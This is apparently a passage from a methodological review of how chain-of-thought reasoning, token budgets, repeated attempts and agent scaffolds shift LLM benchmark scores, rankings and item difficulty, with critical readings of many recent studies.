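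The models' ranking also reverses, even though the arithmetic item became easier by the same amount for both. Without reasoning, both models nearly always fail that item, so their totals differ mainly because of recall. With reasoning, the arithmetic item separates them by 38 points and the recall item by 23, so arithmetic accounts for more of the difference in their totals.

Fir gains more than Elm because one item shifted and the two items draw on different abilities. An analyst who assumed a single ability would report a model-by-condition interaction. Item-level results are needed to identify the cause, but they are not enough to determine whether the item became easier or both models became better at arithmetic. That depends on whether the benchmark is meant to measure arithmetic with or without written working.

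### Which tasks gain

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between direct answers and chain-of-thought answers from 110 papers. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and most reasoned step by step only because they were prompted to.

| Type of task | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Symbolic and algorithmic | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 |
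| Logical reasoning | 6.9 |
| All others | 0.7 |

Accuracy on the tasks in the last row started at only 56 per cent, so the small gain there was not due to a lack of room to improve. In log-odds, average accuracy rose by about 0.46 for the first three types together and 0.03 for the rest.

Sprague and colleagues also tested 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, as much as 95 per cent of the gain from step-by-step reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. This suggests that calculation is responsible, but the questions were sorted partly by what the model wrote, so the same question could count as mathematical for one model and not for another. A DIF analysis needs groups of items that are the same for every model.

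Another experiment supports the serial-computation explanation. The models first wrote a formal plan for a problem, such as a short program, and then either answered at once, worked through the plan step by step, or passed it to software to execute. Working through the plan accounted for much more of the gain than having one, and using the software usually did better still. The written steps evidently helped mainly with carrying out the calculation.

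Reasoning can also help a model recall facts, which complicates the contrast between the two. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in three models and found that it helped with short factual questions. Questions that required several steps gained no more than simple ones. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions was 26 per cent, compared with 21 per cent without reasoning. The extra computation helped even though the text had no useful content. Much of the remaining benefit came from related facts that the model recalled while reasoning.

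*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It concludes that reasoning helps most where direct recall is weakest, as with rare facts and reversed questions. If an article says that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk club, the reversed question asks which band first played there. The table shows the percentage of stored facts that a model could recall.

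| | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, popular facts | 84.6 | 95.9 | 11.3 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, rare facts | 63.3 | 83.4 | 20.1 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5, direct questions | 82.9 | 94.9 | 12 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5, reversed questions | 74 | 93 | 19 | 1.5 |

In both models, rare facts gained far more percentage points than popular ones, and reversed questions gained far more than direct ones. In log-odds, popular facts gained slightly more than rare ones, and reversed questions gained only slightly more than direct ones. The conversion to log-odds is rough because the figures count the facts a model recalled in most attempts, not its chance of success on each item. Still, the data are compatible with a similar shift in log-odds for all these facts, so they give little evidence of differential item functioning (DIF) among recall items.

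The gains are also far larger than Sprague and colleagues found outside mathematics and logic. Newer models with built-in reasoning and the format of the questions may each account for some of the difference. Many of the older tests were multiple choice, where a model only has to recognise the answer. Calderon and colleagues found that reversed questions were harder than direct ones when models had to produce the answer, but not when they chose it from a list.

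### Switching reasoning off in the same model

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with reasoning on and off. Overall accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher with reasoning for GPT-5 and 2.5 points higher for Claude.

| | Right only with reasoning | Right only without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
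| GPT-5, logical reasoning | 26 | 2 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5, reading comprehension | 12 | 1 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4, logical reasoning | 28 | 3 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4, reading comprehension | 5 | 4 | 1.3 |

If reasoning shifts all the items in a section equally, their difficulties cancel, as in the five-term model, and the ratio estimates the factor by which reasoning multiplies the odds of a right answer. Ku concludes that reasoning helps logical inference more than reading in both models, though less clearly in GPT-5. For GPT-5, the ratios are almost the same in the two sections, so they do not support this conclusion. The ratios differ for Claude, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.03, but that result depends on only nine reading questions.

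Random variation is unlikely to explain the overall effect. With reasoning on, shuffling the answer options changed whether the answer was correct for 5 questions with GPT-5 and 11 with Claude. Switching reasoning off changed this for 41 questions with GPT-5 and 40 with Claude.

*PerSo* (2026) tests social understanding in conversations where one person tries to persuade another. The effect of step-by-step reasoning depended on the kind of question. Reasoning helped most on questions about emotion, which depend on subtle cues. On questions about beliefs, it lowered the scores of all three sizes of Qwen 3.5 by 1.5 to 2.5 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, and finding them in three related models is only modest evidence of a real effect.

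Other experiments show that reasoning can help one model and harm another on the same task, which is a model-by-condition interaction. On tasks about the letters in words, *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that reasoning made Qwen 3.6 27B worse and made almost no difference to Gemma 4 31B. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured the longest sequence that models could count accurately. Reasoning raised this limit by 64 and 113 per cent in two related models and did not change it in two others. It lowered the limit by 40 per cent in Gemma 4 26B, which kept recounting until it ran out of tokens.

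All such comparisons assume that the model answers directly when its reasoning mode is off. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found that it often does not. With reasoning off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote explicit inferences in 99.9 per cent of its responses to open-ended questions. Such inferences were least common on yes-or-no questions and more common on multiple-choice ones.

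In five models whose reasoning mode could be fully disabled, a strict instruction to give only the answer raised the share of open-ended responses without extra text from almost zero to about 40 per cent. It also lowered accuracy on those questions by about 15 points, while accuracy on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions stayed relatively stable. A comparison that only turns reasoning mode on or off can therefore understate the benefit of written steps, especially on open-ended questions. The LSAT results may have this problem too, because Ku's default prompt did not forbid an explanation. Sprague and colleagues avoided it by checking that direct answers appeared early in the output.

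### Could configural invariance be tested?

Configural invariance would fail if the items grouped into different abilities with and without step-by-step reasoning. That could happen if models that answer immediately solve arithmetic items mainly by remembering results from their training data. The arithmetic items would then group with the recall items, and would form a separate group only when the models worked through the steps.

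Factor analysis could test whether step-by-step reasoning changes the ability a benchmark measures, but existing studies do not separate results obtained with and without it. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed the results of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks and found that standard criteria supported a single factor. Each configuration was a base model at one reasoning setting. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar result with 156 models, with one factor accounting for 75 per cent of the variance. Both studies used data from the company Artificial Analysis, so they are not independent.

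A strong general factor does not establish that the factor structure is the same with and without reasoning, because it can arise when newer or larger models do better at everything. In Zhu's data, release date alone explained about half of the variation in the first factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found a dominant factor in another leaderboard's data that seemed to stand in for model size. These studies also used total scores on each benchmark or task, which cannot show whether reasoning changes the ability that an individual item measures.

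Item-level studies show that the necessary analysis is feasible. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) found that questions from GSM8K, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA were prominent on three different factors. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin, 2026) analysed 1,000 open models on 14,042 MMLU questions and concluded that the total score reflects factual recall more than reasoning. Choosing the 50 best models by their score on science and mathematics instead of their total score would change about 22 per cent of the selection.

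MMLU therefore resembles the test that Elm and Fir took, and reasoning could change what its total measures. The total will depend more on calculation if reasoning lets models solve calculation questions they would otherwise fail, but more on recall if it makes those questions so easy that every model gets them right.

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) comes close to the missing DIF test, but it places reasoning models and ordinary models on one Rasch scale with a single difficulty for each item, which assumes there is no DIF between them. The order of difficulties hardly changes when items can also differ in discrimination, but that does not show that the same items are hard for both kinds of model. A proper test would use models that can run with reasoning on and off, and would let each item's difficulty differ between the two conditions, much as *Does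 Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* did for translations.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats comparisons between prompt variants as a matter of reliability that requires no invariance test. That is reasonable for rewordings that shouldn't change the task, but step-by-step reasoning changes how the model can reach its answer.

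### Does answering at once still matter?

Most current frontier models reason by default, so an evaluator can usually rank them by running them all with reasoning on. Older scores are harder to compare. If a model from 2022 answered a mathematics benchmark directly and a current one reasoned first, the gap between their scores includes the effect of reasoning first. To estimate that effect, the evaluator would need to run at least one of the models both ways.

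Companies turn reasoning off to save time and money. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) argues that models without reasoning remain important for this purpose, and cites a benchmark with 72 domains in which reasoning helps little or not at all. A score obtained with reasoning could still be a poor guide to how a model performs without it, because Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models could recall 10 to 20 per cent of the facts only by reasoning.

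The direct condition also matters to safety researchers, because a model that could plan without writing anything down would be harder to monitor. For *Beyond Chains of Thought*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2025) designed 4,000 items that leave no room for written steps. Each item gives the model two statements and asks it to reply in English if the first is true and in another language if the second is true. The second is always true, so the model has to solve the problem before writing its first word. GPT-4.5 scored highest of the 18 models tested, at about 75 per cent.

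To check for shortcuts, Hagendorff and Fabi reversed some of the items so that replying in English was correct, and the models averaged 86.5 per cent. They take this as evidence of real reasoning, but a model that always replied in English would have scored 100 per cent. The original scores may therefore depend both on how readily a model switches language and on what it can work out without visible steps.

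## How do token budgets and repeated attempts change scores and rankings?

A larger token budget raises most scores. It can also change which model ranks first, because some models need far more tokens than others to finish an answer. A model that fails an item may be unable to solve it, or may have run out of tokens before reaching the right answer, just as a student can run out of time in an exam.

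Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, count these two kinds of failure separately. They gave ten open-weight models 1,387 competition mathematics questions, ten times each, with a limit of 4,096 output tokens. Two of the models had almost the same score (all figures in per cent):

| | Right | Wrong | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 87.3 | 11.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.2 | 2.1 | 9.7 |

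With a larger limit, Qwen3 14B could reach at most 88.3 per cent, because it had already finished nearly every answer. Qwen3.5 9B could score between 88.2 and 97.9 per cent. Gemma 4 31B led with 97.3 per cent, but four models with more unfinished answers would overtake it if all those answers turned out to be right.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar difference between six models after lowering the token limit from 256,000 to between 1,000 and 32,000. How much accuracy a model lost depended more on how many tokens it normally used than on its accuracy without a tight limit. Average use ranged from 4,844 tokens for Gemini 3 Flash to 18,099 for Qwen 3.6 Plus.

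### Success curves

A cumulative success curve shows the share of items that a model has solved by each point in its token use. If the model gives one answer per item, the height of the curve at budget B is

P(right by B) = P(finished by B) × P(right | finished by B)

A score at a single budget is one point on this curve. Take two invented models: Hazel answers briefly, while Rowan works slowly but can solve more. Their scores, in per cent, are:

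| Token budget | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel | 30 | 45 | 50 | 51 |
| Rowan | 5 | 30 | 58 | 72 |

Hazel leads by 15 points when the token limit is 4,000, but Rowan leads by 8 when it is 16,000. Readers often cannot tell which limit produced a published score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that 42 of the 61 sources of benchmark results it checked gave no token limit.

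### What larger budgets add

McFadyen and colleagues work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. For this June 2026 study, they ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks. They added earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, bringing the total to 12 models.

All six models used the same simple scaffold, which replaced the earlier part of a run with a summary whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens. Token budgets ranged from 5 million per run on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects, to 100 million on a simulated attack on a company network. The budgets covered everything the model read and wrote, including its reasoning.

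On the five main benchmarks, a model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended early if three or more submissions in a row meant the same thing. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on its answers and five times without. The success curve counts a task as solved once any submission is correct, so it can never fall.

The table shows the average gain when the budget increases from the top of the usual range to the largest tested. The number after the ± sign is the spread between models. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

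| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest budget | Gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
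| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

On the first two benchmarks, the spread is nearly as large as the gain, so some models gained a lot and others very little. This is a model-by-condition interaction, at least in percentage points. The FrontierMath figure is the less certain of the two because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems, each worth 8 points.

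TerminalBench gained little because its budget rose by only a little more than a third. Per tenfold increase in budget, it gained almost as much as FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The usual budget in the table also corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, but the median task allows only 15 minutes. Many published TerminalBench scores may therefore understate what the models can do by more than 1.3 points.

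SWE-Bench Pro's curve is nearly flat above 16 million tokens. But some evaluators stop at 50 turns, or roughly half a million tokens, and the 0.3 points do not include what a model would gain between half a million and 16 million tokens.

A flat curve can also reflect the rule for ending a run. Without feedback, every HealthBench run and 98 per cent of those on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, not because it ran out of tokens. Another scaffold might have put the remaining tokens to use.

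Newer models usually made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, scores for the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off first, while those for later models mostly kept improving. On 71 hacking exercises, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in budget. They also tended to solve their first tasks at smaller budgets, though this pattern was weaker. McFadyen and colleagues do not count how often rankings reversed, but larger budgets probably widened the gaps between models more often than they changed the order. If so, a small budget would understate the newest models' lead without reversing the order. Similarly, in the SAT experiments, extra time helped the weakest students little and the rest more.

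### Reach, efficiency and reliability

McFadyen and colleagues separately estimate three reasons a newer model's curve can be higher: reach, efficiency and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks the model solves in at least two independent runs. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve those tasks, and reliability is the share of runs in which it solves them.

Reach grew on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which excluded the simulated network attack. For tasks of average difficulty, reach rose from the oldest model to the newest by an estimated 63 percentage points on FrontierMath and 49 on the hacking exercises, but only 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

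Token efficiency improved on four benchmarks. The newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the hacking exercises, and about four fifths as many on SWE-Bench Pro. Efficiency showed no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Because newer models also solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens, McFadyen and colleagues repeated the analysis on tasks that every model could solve. In that analysis, the newest model needed about 40 per cent as many tokens as the oldest on the hacking exercises, and the results on the other benchmarks changed little.

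They conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. But the two overlap because a task counts as reached only if the model solves it at least twice. With five runs, a model that has a 20 per cent chance of solving a task on each run will reach it 26 per cent of the time, and one with a 50 per cent chance will reach it 81 per cent of the time. Some of the growth in reach may therefore consist of tasks that older models could already solve occasionally.

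On three benchmarks, reach increased significantly more for harder tasks. Rising ability alone could produce this pattern, as it could with METR's tasks, so the pattern is not evidence of differential item functioning (DIF).

### Telling a model whether it is right

In one of the two conditions, the scaffold reported to the model after each submission whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. The table shows the percentage-point rise in success from the first submission to the last.

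| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback had a statistically clear effect on eventual success only for Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Resubmission itself helped on every benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission helped far more than the extra tokens did, so the number of attempts and the number of tokens are separate parts of the elicitation condition.

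Feedback changes the task because the model no longer has to judge whether its answer is good enough and only has to keep searching until the scaffold accepts one. A programmer with a complete set of tests has this kind of feedback, but a doctor giving advice does not. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model could have kept guessing among the options until one was accepted.

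Even the condition without feedback is more generous than an ordinary test, because any right submission counts towards the curve. A model that can narrow every question to five equally likely answers would score 20 per cent with one submission and 100 per cent with five, without knowing any more. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

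### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator can also spend a budget on several independent runs. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of items that at least one of k runs solves. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full budget with ten runs at a tenth of it each (success in per cent):

| | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1 | 78.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7 | 60.6 |
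| TerminalBench | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 |
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 |

The two columns have the same budget, but the model used different amounts of it. A single run on Humanity's Last Exam usually ended early because the model repeated itself, while with ten runs it started from scratch ten times.

The HealthBench gain is also doubtful because a language model marks the answers, and its scores differed from those of two stronger judges with a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. Pass@k counts only the best run, so upward errors inflate it. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel because they go in both directions, which would be true if the runs were averaged. If the errors in ten runs were independent, the largest upward error would average about 0.37, almost as high as the score of 0.38 that counted as success. The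 real effect is smaller because errors on the same question tend to be alike.

Repeated short attempts help only if each is long enough to finish the task. In Jiang and colleagues' data, ten attempts of up to 512 tokens each solved 51 per cent of the mathematics questions, averaged over the ten models, while one attempt of up to 4,096 tokens solved 87 per cent. Repetition also helps less than the average success rate suggests. With a limit of 256 tokens, a single attempt succeeded 5.6 per cent of the time. If that chance had been the same for every model and question, ten attempts would have solved 44 per cent of the questions. They solved only 10.5 per cent, because most of the questions were almost impossible to finish within that limit.

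The choice between one run and several may also affect rankings. Splitting the budget across several runs helped newer models less than older ones on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run than with ten short ones.

### Rankings at seven budgets

*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, August 2026) directly tested whether the leading model changes with the output limit. It compared four open-weight models on 2,017 questions at limits of 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The table shows the leading model at four of these limits and its lead over the runner-up in percentage points. "Llama 70B" is Llama 3.3 70B, "Llama 8B" is Llama 3.1 8B, and "n.s." marks a lead that is not significant at the 5 per cent level.

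| | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 70B, 13.8 | GPT-OSS 20B, 2.6 (n.s.) | GPT-OSS 20B, 12.1 | GPT-OSS 20B, 3.2 |
| MATH-500 | Llama 70B, 7.8 | Llama 70B, 19.4 | Llama 70B, 15.1 | GPT-OSS 20B, 3.7 (n.s.) |
| GPQA Diamond | Llama 8B, 2.6 (n.s.) | Llama 8B, 7.6 | Llama 70B, 13.1 | GPT-OSS 20B, 1.0 (n.s.) |

They conclude that rankings reverse on all three benchmarks. The reversal on GSM8K is clear, since Llama 70B leads by a wide margin at 256 tokens and GPT-OSS 20B by a wide margin at 1,024. On MATH-500, the change of leader could be due to chance. On GPQA Diamond, Llama 8B's lead at 512 tokens is significant on its own (p is about 0.03), but it is one of 12 comparisons, so it could also be due to chance. The model scored 21 per cent there, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so at that limit the benchmark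 mainly measured which model finished its answers.

Most of these changes are probably due to truncation, when a response hits the token limit before it is complete. Qwen3 32B writes long reasoning before answering, so it scored 8 per cent on GSM8K with 256 tokens and 92 per cent with 4,096. Even at 4,096 tokens, it failed to finish 60 per cent of its answers on GPQA Diamond, compared with 0.5 per cent for Llama 70B.

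The prompts did not mention the limit, so in principle a model writes the same text under every limit, and a smaller limit only cuts that text short. The limit should therefore affect scores only when responses reach it. A budget announced in the prompt could also affect shorter responses, because the model might rush as a student does.

To allow for truncation, Guedes de Souza and Panisson also compared the models on questions that all four had finished. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B still led on GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, but Qwen3 32B led on MATH-500 with 87 per cent. These comparisons over-represent questions with short answers, and only 71 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions remained. They show which model leads at the largest limit, but they do not show that the order reverses between limits when every model finishes. The reversals therefore matter to anyone who has to impose a limit, but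 they are not evidence that a larger budget changes how well the models reason.

### Right answers that disappear

Guedes de Souza and Panisson found that models answered some questions correctly at a small token limit but incorrectly at a larger one. The share of such questions ranged from 3.6 per cent (GPT-OSS 20B on GSM8K) to 25.8 per cent (Llama 8B on GPQA Diamond). The second figure was still 19.1 per cent after they excluded truncated answers. They attribute these losses to "overthinking", in which a model reaches a right answer but keeps reasoning and ends with a wrong one.

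Their design makes that explanation unlikely. The models ran at temperature zero, and raising the limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens cannot by itself change an answer that was finished within 512. On GSM8K, Qwen3 32B sometimes finished a right answer under a small limit and then ran out of tokens under a larger one, so it can't have written the same text both times. Variation between runs is a more plausible cause, especially since three different companies' servers ran Llama 8B.

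The models also lost mostly different questions. Of the questions that at least one model lost without truncation, two or more models lost only 10 per cent on GSM8K, 6 per cent on MATH-500 and 14 per cent on GPQA Diamond. Guedes de Souza and Panisson conclude that overthinking is specific to each model, but chance would produce similar figures. If four models each lost a random 10 per cent of questions, about 15 per cent of the lost questions would be lost by two or more models. If each lost 5 per cent, the figure would be about 8 per cent. Repeating the test several times at one limit would have shown how many answers change when the budget stays the same.

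### Does longer reasoning make answers worse?

Many researchers believe that longer reasoning eventually lowers accuracy. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes accuracy as rising to a peak as reasoning gets longer, then falling.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) report in *When More Thinking Hurts* that accuracy on 60 AIME problems peaked and then fell as the token budget grew. They made models continue by adding the word "Wait" whenever one was about to stop. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 55.8 per cent at 12,000 tokens and 54.9 per cent at 16,000. The paper describes one answer per problem, which would make each problem worth 1.7 points, so neither score is possible. The paper also puts the best budget at 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems in another set and 7,500 for the hardest. If that is right, it is an item-by-condition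 interaction, but the impossible AIME scores make the paper weak evidence for it.

A falling curve can also appear when no answer gets worse. Suppose four responses are in progress and three of them currently have the right answer. Two of those three then finish. Only one of the two remaining responses has the right answer, so accuracy among unfinished responses has dropped from 75 to 50 per cent. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, split any such fall into two parts:

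change in accuracy = change in the answers of responses still running + change in which responses are still running

To measure the first part, they interrupted a copy of each response every 512 tokens to request an answer, and let the original continue. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the unfinished responses of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell by 4.4 points. The answers of responses still running improved by 20.0 points, but the departure of finished responses lowered accuracy by 24.4 points. In six models of up to 8 billion parameters, whenever accuracy fell, it was because of the change in which responses were still running.

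Models sometimes lose a right answer when they keep reasoning. Zhou, Rong and Lin took 379 moments at which a smaller DeepSeek model had the right answer and let it continue four times from each. Accuracy dropped by 3.6 points on average. At 348 of these moments all four continuations kept the right answer, so a few problems accounted for the loss. Where the original response had ended wrong, only 48 per cent of new continuations kept the right answer, compared with 98 per cent elsewhere. Run-to-run noise would not produce that difference, so a few mathematics problems do seem to become harder for this model when it reasons longer. The analysis covers one small model, and other models might lose the right answer on different problems or on none.

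### Does the budget change which items are hard?

Changing the token budget should change which items are harder, because items differ in how much work they need. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a short trick question, which takes it 500 tokens, and always solves a long routine calculation if it can use 3,000. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, it still has a 50 per cent chance on the trick question but cannot finish the calculation. With 4,000 tokens, its chance on the trick question is the same, but it always solves the calculation, which is now the easier item.

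None of the budget studies compares how items rank by difficulty at different budgets. McFadyen and colleagues give each task a single difficulty, the median success rate across models. Guedes de Souza and Panisson average each question's difficulty over all models and limits. With four models and one answer from each, a question can have only five levels of difficulty at any one limit, too few to rank the questions reliably.

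Jiang and colleagues have much richer data, but their statistical model largely assumes the answer. It predicts the rate at which an AI model will complete a right answer at each point in an unfinished response. It assumes that each question raises or lowers this rate by the same factor at every response length and for every AI model. The predictions fit less well when Jiang and colleagues look at easy and hard questions separately. In both AI models examined this way, right answers to the easiest questions at first came sooner than predicted, and those to the hardest came later. The gap between easy and hard questions may therefore be wider at small budgets than at large ones, though the misfit could also mean that the statistical model describes the questions poorly.

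Their records would allow a direct test without new runs. The records include the length of every response, so an analyst can work out which answers would have counted as right under any smaller limit. With ten attempts per question, the analyst could also measure how much the questions' order of difficulty varies by chance at each limit.

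## Does the scaffold change which tasks are solved and which model leads?

Changing the scaffold often reorders models that are close in ability, but it seldom puts a weak model ahead of a strong one. The effect on a single model's score ranges from nothing to almost 50 percentage points. Results differ so much between studies mainly because the studies compare different models and scaffolds, and because many run each combination only once.

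### How a scaffold affects a score

Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to repair a program. The scaffold (often called a "harness") first builds the context, the text that the model reads, from the task, general instructions and a list of tools. It then parses the model's reply to see whether it contains a tool call, a final answer or neither. If there is a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool and returns the result to the model. If the call fails, the scaffold may retry it, report the error to the model or end the run. The scaffold also shortens or summarises the record of the run when it grows too long, and decides when to stop, for example after 50 steps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that each of these steps affects the score, while the published result usually names only the model.

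Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, describe a failure at the step of running tools. Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image using the image editor GIMP. In both scaffolds tested, PI and openJiuwen, its script didn't quit GIMP, so the command never finished. PI sets no time limit on commands, and the run sat idle until the task's 40-minute deadline. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported the timeout. The model then found its mistake, checked the image and passed. The pass was partly luck, because the stuck command had already saved the right image.

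*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a different failure, at the summarising step. The scaffold Nanobot saves space by replacing tool results with short notices. In 38 of the 237 DeepSeek-V4-Flash runs that the researchers inspected, Nanobot replaced results that the model had not yet seen. On one repair task, the model kept re-reading small pieces of the source code and did not start writing its solution until its 46th request.

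A scaffold can also hide differences between models by handling steps of the task for them. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The benchmark's standard scaffold automatically retries failed requests, removes duplicates and submits the result. On a task with duplicated records, seven models submitted identical, correct data through this scaffold. When the models had to take these steps themselves, four still got a perfect score of 1, GPT-4o averaged 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B got 0. Part of that spread reflects how reliably a model can copy out a long list of records, which the standard scaffold doesn't require.

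### Three scaffolds on GAIA

GAIA is a benchmark of questions for a general assistant, which has to browse the web, read files and combine several steps. For *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, published in June 2026, Jason Starace registered the predictions and the analysis before collecting any data. Five models answered 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2, three times each, in three scaffolds:

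- ReAct, in which the model alternates between thinking about the next step and taking it.
- A three-role scaffold, in which the same model acts in turn as a planner, an actor who uses the tools, and a rater who checks the answer.
- A plan-first scaffold, in which the model writes a full plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The table shows accuracy on Level 2 in per cent, leaving out runs that a software error ended.

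| | ReAct | Three-role | Plan-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

A different model leads in each column. Opus has the largest gap, 28 points between ReAct and the three-role scaffold. Starace had predicted a gap of at least 10 points for at least one model on Level 1, and Haiku's was 25. A small gap between a model's best and worst of three scores, such as GPT-5.5's 6 points, may be partly noise.

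The registered test for a model-by-condition interaction was a logistic regression in which each question has its own difficulty. Letting the scaffold's effect differ between models improved the fit far more than chance would explain (χ² = 83 on 8 degrees of freedom, counting errors as wrong answers). This χ² somewhat overstates the evidence, because the regression treats a model's three attempts at a question as independent after accounting for the question's difficulty. But a third of that value would still be significant (p < 0.001).

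Starace also predicted that the strongest models would be the least affected, but that prediction failed. On Level 1, the gaps for the three Claude models shrank with ability, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on Level 2, the gaps were 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus.

ReAct ran with a full web browser and no text editor, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and an editor. Opus's 28-point gap could therefore come from the tools as much as from the division into roles. Only the three-role and plan-first scaffolds had the same tools, and Opus's scores on those two differ by about 1 point. When moved from three-role to plan-first, Haiku lost 26 points and Sonnet lost 3, while Gemini gained 11 and GPT-5.5 gained 4. So the effect of the scaffold still depends on the model when the tools match, and Gemini rises from third place to first.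 But Haiku, the weakest model, has by far the largest gap, so the failed prediction is poor evidence that scaffolds matter more as models improve.

The second difficulty is a software error. Anthropic's service returned an error code that ended 314 runs, all of them with Claude models and none with ReAct. If these runs count as wrong, Opus's gap falls from 28 points to 14, and GPT-5.5 replaces it as the leader in the three-role scaffold. Leaving them out assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. That assumption is probably too generous, because the error tended to occur after a run had grown long enough for the software to drop earlier web addresses from the context, and long runs are more likely on hard questions. The true gap probably lies between the two figures.

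Starace had also planned to run the models with reasoning on, but turned it off in every run because the costs were hard to predict. Writing a plan lets a model work through intermediate steps that it would otherwise work through in its reasoning, so the two planning scaffolds may help less with models that reason by default, as most frontier models now do.

### The best scaffold for each model

Li and colleagues tested newer models in a larger grid. They ran five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks of computer work, and added the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models, for 66 configurations in all. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks, the models solved these numbers of tasks out of 63:

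| | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 |
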